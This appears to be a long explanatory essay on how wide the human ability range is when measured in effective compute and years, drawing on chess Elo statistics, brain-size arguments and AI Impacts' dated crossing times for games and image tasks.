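# How wide is the range of human ability, measured in compute and in time?

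## What is the human range, and how can its width be measured?

The human range on a task is the span from a stated low level of human performance to the best human level. In chess it might run from a beginner to the world champion, and in mathematics from a school pupil to the strongest living researcher. Artificial intelligence (AI) has reached this range in many fields and passed the top of it in some. The crossing time is the number of years between AI first matching the low end and first exceeding the high end. People who write about the future of AI disagree about how long crossings take, in good part because they measure the range in different ways.

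### A four-step argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, defended a picture of intelligence as a long scale on which a "village idiot" and Einstein stand almost at the same point. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out what people go on to infer from that picture (the group studies the pace of AI progress). With a last step about safety research added, the argument runs:

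1. Humans span a small part of the scale of cognitive performance.
2. AI moves along that scale at some rate.
3. AI therefore passes from the bottom of the human range to the top in a short time.
4. Researchers therefore have only a short time to test alignment methods, the techniques meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, on systems of roughly human ability.

The period in the last step is the testing window, the time in which the strongest available AI systems are roughly human-level at the work that matters. It differs from a crossing time, which applies to a single task, including tasks such as draughts that don't affect anyone's safety.

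The main support for the first step is the close similarity of human brains. The best-known evidence against the third is historical. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took over 30 years to cross the human range in draughts and about 20 in the video game StarCraft, though only 3 in image classification. Neither kind of evidence can settle anything unless steps 1 and 2 use the same scale. If the range is "small" in IQ points but the rate of progress is measured in some other unit, we can't infer how long the crossing will take.

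### Compute as the common scale

Compute can serve as that unit. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a system. Test-time compute is the number the finished system uses to answer a question or choose a move. Both numbers are huge and grow by multiplication, so people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and three are a factor of a thousand.

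Raw training compute misses part of the progress, because researchers also find algorithms that get more out of each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by measuring how much training compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result. If a developer uses ten times as many operations to train a new system, and a better algorithm makes each operation worth three old ones, effective compute has gone up thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

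Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* shows how to estimate the algorithmic part. The institute, which tracks AI trends, fitted an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores against training compute for a family of language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then estimated how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. This multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, was roughly ten, or one OOM, on three tests of science and mathematics. But a technique that gives a tenfold gain on mathematics problems may give almost none in medicine, so a system's effective compute can differ from task to task. Reasoning models also use more compute at test time, which a figure in training compute leaves out.

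With width and speed in the same unit, the crossing time follows by division:

**crossing time = width of the range in OOMs of effective compute ÷ OOMs gained per year**

AI would need fifty years to cross a hypothetical range five orders of magnitude (OOMs) wide if the field gained a tenth of an OOM per year, and five years if it gained one OOM per year. If the rate changes, the crossing time is the number of years it takes for the yearly gains to add up to the width. Someone who knows only that a crossing took decades can't tell whether the range was wide or the progress slow. Much of the argument between the "narrow band" side and the "it took decades" side arises because the first is talking about the width and the second about the width divided by a rate.

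### Elo ratings

Chess has unusually good data on human ability, thanks to the rating system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. If player A has a rating D points above player B's, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. A takes ten points for every one that B takes, so the odds are ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A lead of 200 points gives E = 0.76.

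The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a rating of 2000 doesn't mean twice the ability of a rating of 1000. Ratings are also comparable only within a pool of players who play each other. A player rated 1800 on a website and one rated 1800 by FIDE, the International Chess Federation, may differ considerably in strength.

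### Who counts

For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a set of levels from Wikipedia: about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for professional level. The highest rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from May 2014. He was 2,082 points above the beginner level, which by Elo's formula means odds of about 160,000 to one in his favor. No match could confirm those odds, which are inferred through a long chain of players rated in between.

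Even "average" is hard to define. World Chess, a chess company, puts the global average rating near 800 and adds that most people who play will never reach 1500. The number is rough, but the two claims are compatible if 1500 describes people who join clubs and 800 describes everybody who plays. AI Impacts points out that on most tasks human performance extends all the way to the bottom, because some people, such as those in a coma, can't do the task at all. The definition of the human range therefore requires a *stated* low level.

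The human range can include people with little or no practice at the task (the population range) or only people who have practised seriously (the trained range). In chess, the population range is 2,082 rating points, from beginner to the record. The span from professional level to the record is 682 points, about a third as wide.

The world's top 10,000 players seem to span roughly 650 points. The champion is rated about 2850, and on FIDE's list of July 2015 one has to go down to about 2200 to find 10,000 active players. A rougher estimate puts the 10,000th player at about 2400 and the span at roughly 450 points, but only about 2,200 active players on that list had 2400 or more. Including inactive players would raise the 10,000th player's rating and shrink the span a little. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, counted 20,088 active and inactive players at 2200 or above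 in January 2024. On either estimate, the top 10,000 cover between a fifth and a third of the population range, though they are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of people who have played chess.

Practice accounts for much of the rest. World Chess reports that by most estimates an adult needs four to six years of dedicated work to reach a rating of 2000, and that some people never reach it. AI Impacts measured the short crossing in image classification from untrained to trained human level, so its two ends could also be the same person before and after a course of study. Yudkowsky's village idiot and Einstein differ in schooling as well as in talent.

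In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), AI researcher Richard Ngo argues for comparing AI with experts. He writes that beating "most humans" at coding or chess isn't well defined, because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. This seems right for the testing window, because the relevant jobs, including AI research, are done by people with years of training. It also means that a crossing time measured from beginner level overstates how long AI will spend within the professional range.

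The high end also depends on who plays chess. China has only about 658 active players on FIDE's list, against more than 32,000 for India. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, explains that people in China who take to board games mostly play xiangqi, a rival game. The record rating of 2882 is therefore the highest only among people who took up chess. The high end also changes over time. By Friedel's figures, the thirty highest-rated players averaged 2661 in 1993 and 2747 in 2025. Some of that rise may be drift in the ratings, but AI Impacts suspects that the human record would be lower if top players had no chess programs to learn from.

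### What a rating point is worth

Jeff Sonas, a consultant who has analysed the rating system for FIDE over many years, compared predicted with actual scores in five years of games at standard time controls. Players with a 200-point rating lead should have scored 76% but scored 68%, which is the score Elo's formula gives for a lead of about 130 points.

The distortion is large at the lower end. Players rated near 1000 should have scored 8% against opponents rated near 1400, but they scored 19%, as expected of a player rated 1144. Players rated near 2000 performed like 1731-rated players against the same opposition. The two groups were therefore 1,000 points apart on the list but only 587 apart in performance. Sonas found that performance gaps were about 60% of rating gaps wherever he looked between 1000 and 2000, with smaller deviations among masters. His explanation is that newcomers enter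 the list underrated and take points from established players, who become underrated in turn, so ratings at the bottom of the list keep falling.

FIDE changed the rules in response on 1 March 2024, according to its *New Rating Regulations and Compression*. It added 0.40 × (2000 − rating) to every standard rating below 2000, so a rating of 1500 became 1700, and it raised the lowest possible rating from 1000 to 1400. The rule change alone reduced the distance from the bottom of the list to Carlsen's record from 1,882 points to 1,482, or by about a fifth.

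The 2,082-point gap between a beginner and Carlsen's record is somewhat unreliable. FIDE's list did not include players rated as low as 800 in those years, so the two ratings come from different pools of players. The lower half of the scale was also stretched. Neither problem changes the order of the players or the conclusion that a wide gap separates a beginner from Carlsen, but both affect any calculation that divides the gap by a rate.

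### Points, ranks and standard deviations

Besides rating points, people measure the human range by rank within a profession and by standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of spread around an average. Within one game and one pool, all three put the players in the same order. They disagree about which of two gaps is the larger. FIDE's list of July 2015 makes this visible:

| Rating | Active players at or above it | Factor by which the group shrank over the last 100 points |
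|---|---|---|
| 2200 | 10,385 | |
| 2300 | 5,062 | 2.1 |
| 2400 | 2,193 | 2.3 |
| 2500 | 773 | 2.8 |
| 2600 | 231 | 3.3 |
| 2700 | 44 | 5.3 |
| 2800 | 4 | 11 |

The steps from 2200 to 2300 and from 2700 to 2800 are equal in rating points. In places on the list, the lower step is over a hundred times bigger, because someone who climbs it overtakes more than 5,000 people, compared with 40 for the upper step. But the upper step is far bigger if rank is counted in multiples, as when the hundredth-best engineer is called "ten times rarer" than the thousandth-best.

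Measuring the range in standard deviations (SDs) requires assuming a distribution, usually a bell curve, and deciding whom to include. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* gives 297,286 active players on the standard list in 2026. On a bell curve, the best of that many people is about 4.5 SDs above the median. With the same skill, the champion would be 3.7 SDs above the median if only the top 10,000 players were counted, and 5.8 if 300 million casual players were counted.

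Forecasters convert differences in human ability into compute. One common conversion uses SD per OOM, the number of standard deviations (SDs) of human ability that a system gains from each order of magnitude (OOM), or tenfold increase, in effective compute. Dividing the width of the human range in SDs by SD per OOM gives its width in OOMs. An alternative assumes that each OOM multiplies a system's rank by a fixed factor.

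Suppose a profession has two million members, and compare a gain of 1 SD per OOM with a twentyfold gain in rank per OOM (again for illustration). Going from the median member to the best takes 4.9 OOMs on the first assumption and 4.6 on the second, but the progress is distributed differently. Moving up one SD from the median, to about rank 317,000, takes 1 OOM on the first assumption and 0.4 on the second. Moving from rank 63 to rank 1 takes 0.9 OOMs on the first and 1.4 on the second. So even if two forecasters agree on the total crossing time, the one who thinks in ranks will expect AI to pass ordinary professionals quickly and the best ones more slowly, while the one who thinks in SDs will expect a steadier pace.

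### Thinking time and tools

A measurement of the human range also has to specify how much time people are given. In chess, each player has well under an hour for a rapid game, hours for a standard game, and days for each move in correspondence play. The same person plays better with more time, so the best human level rises as well. Rating lists can't show by how much, because each list is a separate rating pool. The ten best rapid players average 2,745 in ChessStats' *Top Rapid Chess Players* and the ten best standard players average 2,778, but the 33-point gap doesn't measure a difference in the quality of their moves.

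For a machine, thinking time is test-time compute, which depends as much on the hardware as on how long the machine runs. Around 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov, then world champion, while programs on ordinary home computers were rated 2400 to 2500. Whether AI had reached the top of the human range by then depended on the hardware it was allowed to use.

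Extra time also helped strong humans more than it helped programs. Programs of that period examined enormous numbers of positions, while strong humans examined a few well-chosen ones and, given days, could follow the critical lines much deeper. In correspondence chess, humans probably stayed ahead for some years after Kasparov lost over the board.

The human range also depends on whether people may use tools. If a chess player may consult a program, the best "human" level is at least the program's level, so the top of the range rises with the machines it is supposed to measure. Programs then finish crossing the range only when a human partner adds nothing to their play. In chess that seems to have happened around 2016, when human-and-program pairs began to lose to programs playing alone, about ten years after programs had clearly passed every unaided player. Whether to allow tools is a real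 question outside chess too, because most professionals work with tools and colleagues.

Ngo sets test-time compute aside for general AI, guessing that any system that can do a task will almost always do it with a negligible share of the world's compute. That may hold for most office work. In chess, ignoring test-time compute would have hidden the main fact about 1997, which is that beating the world champion took a specialized supercomputer.

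### Why no single ruler covers general ability

The four-step argument is about intelligence in general, for which nobody has an equivalent of the Elo list. AI Impacts names IQ as one measure of cognitive performance and chess Elo as a narrower one, but says that no existing measure is meaningful across the space of possible minds. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score measures a person's standing relative to other people. It doesn't show whether the whole human distribution is wide or narrow compared with anything outside it.

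Output measures look more promising but have their own problems. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which William Shockley found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. On one Putnam examination, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. AI Impacts takes such differences as a sign that the human range is substantial compared with the range of ability below it, but grants that learning and non-cognitive skills may explain much of them. Also, a researcher who writes ten times as many papers doesn't necessarily have ten times as much of whatever a developer would have to build.

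AI Impacts would most like to measure how difficult it is to build a machine at each level of ability, but it offers no formal unit for this. Effective compute is a candidate, and a decent one where developers have trained many systems of different sizes on the same task. Measuring general ability would still require combining tasks, which means deciding how much each one counts. Without those weights, we couldn't rank a system that multiplies faster than any person but plans a month's work worse than most professionals.

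Ngo uses human working time as another attempt at a common scale. He calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia. A one-hour AGI sits exams and diagnoses patients, and a one-month AGI writes large pieces of software and makes new scientific discoveries. Ngo extends the scale to groups by defining a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people who work together for time *t*. He expects the first 100*t*-AGI to be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*. If so, AI will exceed the human range at short tasks long before it reaches the top of the range at long ones, and the date it reaches "human level" will depend on the length of the task.

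A commenter on the post objected that a second of Edward Witten's thought about string theory draws on decades of study, so timing the answer leaves out most of the time that went into it. Ngo replied that it is unfair to test an AI on the very questions an expert has been working on, and that building up such understanding itself counts as a month-long task. The commenter also doubted that tasks of equal length are equally hard for AI. Following the plot of an enormously long novel and designing a new kind of laser sensor may both take a person a month, but he thought AI would soon manage the first and would need new algorithms for the second. Ngo agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess. This is an empirical question. If AI masters long tasks at about the same time, the testing window has a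 fairly clear start and end. If it doesn't, AI could be superhuman at some month-long work for years while remaining below the experts at the rest.

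## Does the similarity of human brains show that the range is narrow?

The usual case for a narrow human range starts from brain anatomy. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008) contrasts two drawings of a scale of intelligence. The everyday drawing has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky's own puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, and the scale continues far beyond them. He argues that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to engine tweaks, but the "brain-design-distance" between the two men is far smaller than the distance between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected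 that Einstein should be far to the right, but Yudkowsky thought that side belonged to things like a planet-sized computer.

The drawing claims that there is a lot of room above Einstein, and that he and the village idiot are close together compared with their distance from what lies below them. The first claim could be true without the second, since a planet-sized computer might outdo Einstein even if the village idiot were far behind him. The second claim is the one that matters for how long AI takes to cross the human range, because AI approaches that range from below.

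*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to suggest that the village idiot differs less from Einstein than Einstein does from a superintelligence. Bostrom also writes that, on a less parochial view, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth). He treats the growth of a machine's intelligence as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). In those terms, the claim about brains is that recalcitrance is low between the village idiot and Einstein. Bostrom concludes that a fast or medium-speed rise to superintelligence looks likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. Katja Grace of AI Impacts summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) but doesn't think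 it holds.

The blogger Scott Alexander put dates on the idea in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, then for all we know it could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. To get from anatomy to a forecast like that, one needs roughly these steps:

1. Any two human brains are nearly identical in design, compared with the brains of other animals or with other brains that could exist.
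2. If two systems are nearly identical in design, someone who can build one needs little more effort to build the other.
3. Little engineering effort therefore separates weak from strong human performance.

The first step is true, but its significance depends on how finely one compares brains. A reader on Overcoming Bias, a blog that carried the essay, pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If brains are compared only by their list of parts, there is almost no difference between a mouse and Einstein. Yudkowsky can answer with finer measures, such as the number of neurons, on which people are closer to each other than to chimpanzees.

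The second step is much weaker. Bostrom himself, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of his book, credits relatively minor changes in brain size and organization with the great leap in ability from apes to humans. If so, two people with similar brains could still differ greatly in ability. Learning widens the gap further. One of Alexander's readers compared an adult with a newborn on a test of visual patterns. The adult wins by an enormous margin, even though the newborn has, if anything, the better hardware. Two language models can likewise share nearly all their code but differ a thousandfold in training compute, which a comparison of their designs would not show.

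### Harmful mutations

AI Impacts makes another argument against the second step by asking why people differ at all. Every child carries some mutations that neither parent had, and some of them impair the brain. Natural selection takes many generations to remove harmful mutations, so they accumulate until selection removes them as fast as new ones appear.

Suppose that each child has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and that selection removes 1% of these mutations each generation. The average then settles at 100 per person. Chance alone would give people different numbers, with a standard deviation of about 10, so some would carry 75 and others 125. The size of the resulting differences in ability depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the harm that an average mutation does, not on how hard it is to build a better brain.

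We should therefore expect people to differ noticeably in ability whether brains are easy or hard to improve, so these differences are little evidence either way. AI Impacts compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine, which often makes the machine worse but doesn't show that it was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's, but nobody would conclude that AI developers could easily get from one level of performance to the other. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet by AI Impacts' figures the fastest run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast.

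The second step fails because damage can make a tiny difference in design cause a large difference in performance, and an engineer who has only the damaged version may not know what to repair. This doesn't show that the range is wide in engineering effort. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and says that knowing more about where human variation comes from could support firmer conclusions. For instance, if spending more energy on thinking made people much smarter, that would suggest that scaling up a mind produces large changes in performance.

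Alexander accepts that mutations may explain why people differ, but thinks the reply leaves the main puzzle unsolved. He says the difference between a mouse and an average person is still far greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein by any objective measure, including the amount of evolutionary work it took. Evolutionary work doesn't fit the human case very well as a measure. The same population produces both the village idiot and Einstein in the same generation, so no evolutionary work separates them that could be compared with the work separating a mouse from a chimpanzee.

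### How much do gaps in output show?

AI Impacts' more direct evidence for a wide range is the tenfold gap among Shockley's researchers and the spread of Putnam scores. Both include only people skilled enough to work in a laboratory or enter a mathematics contest, so the gaps across the whole population should be larger. AI Impacts suggests that, if such gaps are typical, the distance from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the distance from no ability to mediocre ability.

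Someone on Yudkowsky's side would naturally reply that ratios of output are weak evidence of a wide range in ability, and this reply has considerable merit. Suppose that finishing a paper takes six steps, and that output is the product of how well a researcher does each. Someone who is 50% better at every step will produce 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as much. A tenfold gap in papers is therefore compatible with a narrow range in each underlying ability. The Putnam scores are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that the number of entrants who score zero depends on how hard the examiners make the easiest question. On an easier exam, the same students might have scored between 60 and 100.

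### Driving and mental arithmetic

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing, but later found the historical record of slow crossings convincing too. He considers several theories that might reconcile the two. Driving and mental arithmetic are good tests of these theories because human brains seem well suited to driving and badly suited to arithmetic.

Mutations poorly explain the range of ability in both driving and arithmetic. Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had stalled at a level above the worst human drivers and below the best, but his examples of bad drivers are a drunk person and an untrained child, who drive badly because of alcohol and lack of practice, not their genes. In arithmetic, most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads, while a few prodigies multiply ten-digit numbers easily, and it would be odd to say that mutations have damaged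 nearly everyone else.

Another theory is that the brain is purpose-built hardware, and that playing chess or doing sums on it is like building a calculator out of blocks inside the computer game *Minecraft*. Even if the computer is extremely fast, the calculator does only a few operations per second. On this theory, people who are good at chess can use more of the underlying hardware. This fits mental arithmetic, since the brain does far harder computations every time someone catches a ball. It would also explain how small differences in brains lead to large differences in performance. But it implies that people should differ much less at tasks that use the brain's native abilities. Alexander thinks driving uses them if any task does, so he counted the stalled cars as evidence against the theory.

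That test is weaker than it looks, because Alexander gives an impression rather than crash figures, and a stall can mean slow progress instead of a wide range. Arithmetic also shows that machines can cross a wide range of human performance quickly. By the schoolbook method, multiplying two two-digit numbers takes 4 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100. A prodigy who can solve the larger problem does about 25 times as much work, or 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, than a person who can just manage the smaller one. A machine that does thousands of operations per second can do that extra work in a fraction of a second. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, lists arithmetic among the exceptional cases in which machines went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades.

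Alexander's theory of varying sub-abilities does better. A self-driving car may judge distances and react faster than any person, and never get lost, but do worse than most people when there is ice or an animal on the road. Its overall performance then falls inside the human range even if no single ability does. If AI takes less than a year to cross the human range in each of ten sub-abilities, but the ten crossings are spread over two decades, it will take about two decades to surpass people at the whole task. Arithmetic has hardly any separate parts, so the theory correctly implies a quick crossing there. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, similarly argues that even the most capable AI systems can be expected to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a single ranking of minds from less to more intelligent is misleading.

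Alexander was still surprised by how often the superhuman and subhuman parts average out to somewhere within the human range. A decent explanation from one of his readers is that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises a match between humans and computers at compiling spreadsheets or political glad-handing. So the well-known cases where computers crossed the human range slowly are partly a selected sample.

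The last theory is that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong, and that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a modest share of that distance is large. Alexander imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, mutations can pull people a long way below Einstein and still leave them well above any chimpanzee. If a project took five years to reach 20 points and kept up that pace, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein, more than 37 of them between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) also put most of the distance within the human range, on a similar made-up scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200.

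This theory of why machines sometimes cross the human range slowly doesn't fit arithmetic. Humans are further ahead of mice at multiplication than at almost anything else, yet machines still overtook humans quickly. Driving fits better if progress on self-driving cars really did stall, though much of driving consists of recognising objects and moving around them, which other animals also do well.

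Alexander cites brain volumes as support. They ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, and they range from 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. He concludes that the gap within the human sample is about as large as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. The human gap is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres compared with 550 to 775. For compute, the width in OOMs matters, and that depends on ratios. The largest human brain in the sample was 1.4 times the size of the smallest (0.15 OOMs), and the smallest was 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimpanzee's (0.32 to 0.58 OOMs). Measured this way, the gap within the human sample is a quarter to a half of the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. This comparison assumes that volume tracks ability, but Alexander himself notes that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient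 without making it smaller.

He also saw that a wide range would not be entirely reassuring. If evolution raised humans so far above chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, suspects instead that intelligence might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity. That could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent even though their brains are bigger than ours.

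### Elo points per doubling of brain size

Two estimates go further and turn brain volume into a rate at which ability rises with scale. Grace offers hers as a very rough calculation for chess:

1. The standard deviation (SD) of human brain size is about 10%. A doubling is therefore ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7 SDs of brain size.
2. Brain size has a correlation of roughly 1/3 with intelligence. Seven SDs of brain size should therefore go with 7/3, or a little over 2 SDs of intelligence.
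3. One SD of chess performance is about 300 Elo points. If an SD of intelligence is worth half an SD of chess performance, 2 SDs are worth 300 points.

For the last step, Grace also cites a 300-point estimate from Levitt's book *Genius in Chess*, though she calls the estimate unjustified. This would be a big improvement, since a player with a 300-point lead scores about 85%. It is also five to ten times the gain she gives for doubling a chess program's hardware. She suggests that AI that works more like a brain might therefore cross the human range faster than game programs did.

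The third step is imprecise. Grace writes that intelligence might be responsible for half of the variation in chess performance. If "variation" means variance, the usual measure, an SD of intelligence corresponds to 0.7 SDs of chess performance, and the estimate rises to about 420 points. She also ignores that chess players vary less in intelligence than the general population does.

At 300 points per doubling of brain size, the 2,082 points from a beginner to Carlsen's record would take about seven doublings, or a brain more than a hundred times as large. Carlsen doesn't have such a brain, so almost all of the population range in chess must come from something else, and practice is the obvious candidate. The 300-point figure is at best an estimate of what would happen if someone could double the size of a brain and keep everything else in proportion.

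### Standard deviations per order of magnitude

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes much the same calculation for IQ. He assumes that one SD of brain size is 12% of volume and corresponds to 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in brain size is then ln 10 / ln 1.12, or about 20 SDs, which corresponds to 6 SDs of IQ. If training compute is proportional to brain size, a tenfold increase in compute also corresponds to 6 SDs of IQ.

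The figure is sensitive to its inputs. With Grace's 10% and 1/3 in place of 12% and 0.3, the same steps give 8 SDs. Greenblatt is more concerned with the assumption that compute is proportional to brain size, and tries alternatives. When developers make a language model ten times larger, they do best to also train it on about ten times more data, which multiplies training compute by a hundred. If brains scale the same way, one OOM of compute gives only half an OOM of size, and the estimate falls to 3 SDs. Another possibility is that larger brains have more synapses (the connections between neurons) per unit of volume, so that a 12% larger brain does more than 12% more computing.

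The right-hand column below converts each figure into a width, using the gap of 4.9 standard deviations between the median and best members of a profession of two million.

| Assumption about compute | SDs per OOM | Median to best, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to brain volume | 6 | 0.8 |
| Rises faster than volume, halfway to its square | 5 (Greenblatt's figure) | 1.0 |
| Rises with the square of volume | 3 | 1.6 |
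| Data grow in step with brain size | 3 | 1.6 |

The 5 in the second row looks like a mistake. Greenblatt takes a 12% larger brain to do 19% more computing, which gives ln 10 / ln 1.19 × 0.3, or about 4. The error makes little difference to the widths, which all lie between 0.8 and 1.6 OOMs. He also points out that a brain ten times larger uses ten times as much compute whenever it thinks, whereas an AI system with ten times the training compute needs only about three times as much compute to run. This lowers his estimate for a tenfold algorithmic improvement to 4 or 5, and his main text gives a range of 2 to 6.

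If these figures held for AI, the range from an ordinary professional to the best one would be narrow, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A correlation of 0.3 means that brain size accounts for only 9% of the variance in IQ, and even that may not be causal. Greenblatt mentions that aging both shrinks the brain and lowers IQ in other ways, and that people with fewer harmful mutations may have brains that are both larger and better. If half of the association came from such common causes, the estimate would fall from 6 SDs per OOM to 3.

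Extrapolating 20 SDs from a sample of people who mostly lie within 2 SDs of the average is also questionable. Chimpanzees provide a rough check. The middle of Alexander's human sample is 3.3 times the middle of his chimpanzee range, a difference of about 10.5 SDs of brain size. At 0.3 SDs of IQ for each SD of brain size, a chimpanzee should have an IQ of about 53. This would put it level with Yudkowsky's village idiot, which nobody on either side believes. Either differences in brain organization explain much of the gap in ability between apes and humans, or ability rises more steeply with brain size across species than it does among people. Whales and elephants present the opposite problem, because many have larger brains than people and the same extrapolation would make them more intelligent than us.

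Brain volume is also a poor proxy for training compute, because it is more like a model's size than the number of operations used to train it. Two adults of the same age have had about the same number of years to learn, whatever their brain size, so comparing them can't show the effect of more training. Greenblatt counts this as a reason 6 SDs might be too *low*, since AI developers can increase size and data together.

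He doesn't put much weight on the comparison with brains. He thinks measurements on AI models suggest something closer to 1 SD per OOM, and the brain figures raise his best guess only somewhat. He expects AI to move toward the steeper returns seen in brains, at least once systems are quite superhuman, but by then they would already have crossed the human range at the slower rate.

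## How many years did AI take to cross the range in games and perception?

The comparison with brains was an attempt to predict how quickly machines would cross the human range. Machines have already crossed it in several tasks, so we can look up how long those crossings took. AI Impacts has dated six. Four are in games: chess, Go, English draughts (checkers) and StarCraft. The other two are in visual tasks: naming the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and spotting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye. The retinopathy figures date from 2018 and the rest from October 2020.

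| Task | Low end and its evidence | High end and its evidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956, or before 1961: a program shown on television | 1994: six draws with the world champion | about 38, or over 33 |
| Chess | 1957: a graph that puts a program at 800 | 2006: a program's rating of 2902 passes the human record of 2851 | about 49 |
| Go | Before 1987: informed guesses about unrated programs | 2017: a win over the top-ranked player | over 30 |
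| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: the first algorithm, just below expert level | Late 2016: an algorithm on a par with eight eye doctors | "around ten" as stated, 20 by the dates |
| StarCraft | 1998: impressions of people who write programs for the game | December 2018: a 5–0 win over one strong professional | about 21 as stated, 20 by the dates |
| ImageNet | 2012: 15.3% error, against a median of 19% for five volunteers | 2015: 4.5% error, against 5.1% for one trained person | 3 |

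By these dates, five of the six crossings took about 20 years or more, but some of the dates are much better supported than others.

### The low ends

The chess date comes from a graph in the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source. The machine was probably running the Bernstein program, the first complete chess program. Another unsourced graph, from a 2002 article, shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950, several years before any complete program existed. AI Impacts used Moravec's date, partly because the later date makes the range look narrower. The date is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If programs had not reached 800 until 1967, the crossing would still have taken 39 years.

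AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies on a program by Arthur Samuel, who showed it on television in 1956. Part of the evidence for the program's strength is that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points around the time the company's shareholders saw it, which is weak evidence of how well it played. But the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer wrote in his history of computer draughts that the program easily beat novices, which is enough to show that it had reached the low end of the human range if that is set at beginner level.

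Early Go programs didn't play in human tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) instead relies on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by the contributors to a Go wiki. These estimates suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, though they could have reached that level earlier. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years.

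The evidence for when AI reached the low end of the human range is weakest for StarCraft. The game's built-in computer opponent doesn't count because it can see what the other player is doing, which a human can't. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, had the impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs that a program without this advantage could have beaten a new player as early as the year the game came out.

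In chess, draughts and StarCraft, programs reached beginner level within about five years of being able to play at all, and spent decades above it. On ImageNet, the pattern was reversed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that it took over 14 years to get from the first well-known image classifier to the level of an untrained person, but only 3 more to reach the level of a trained one.

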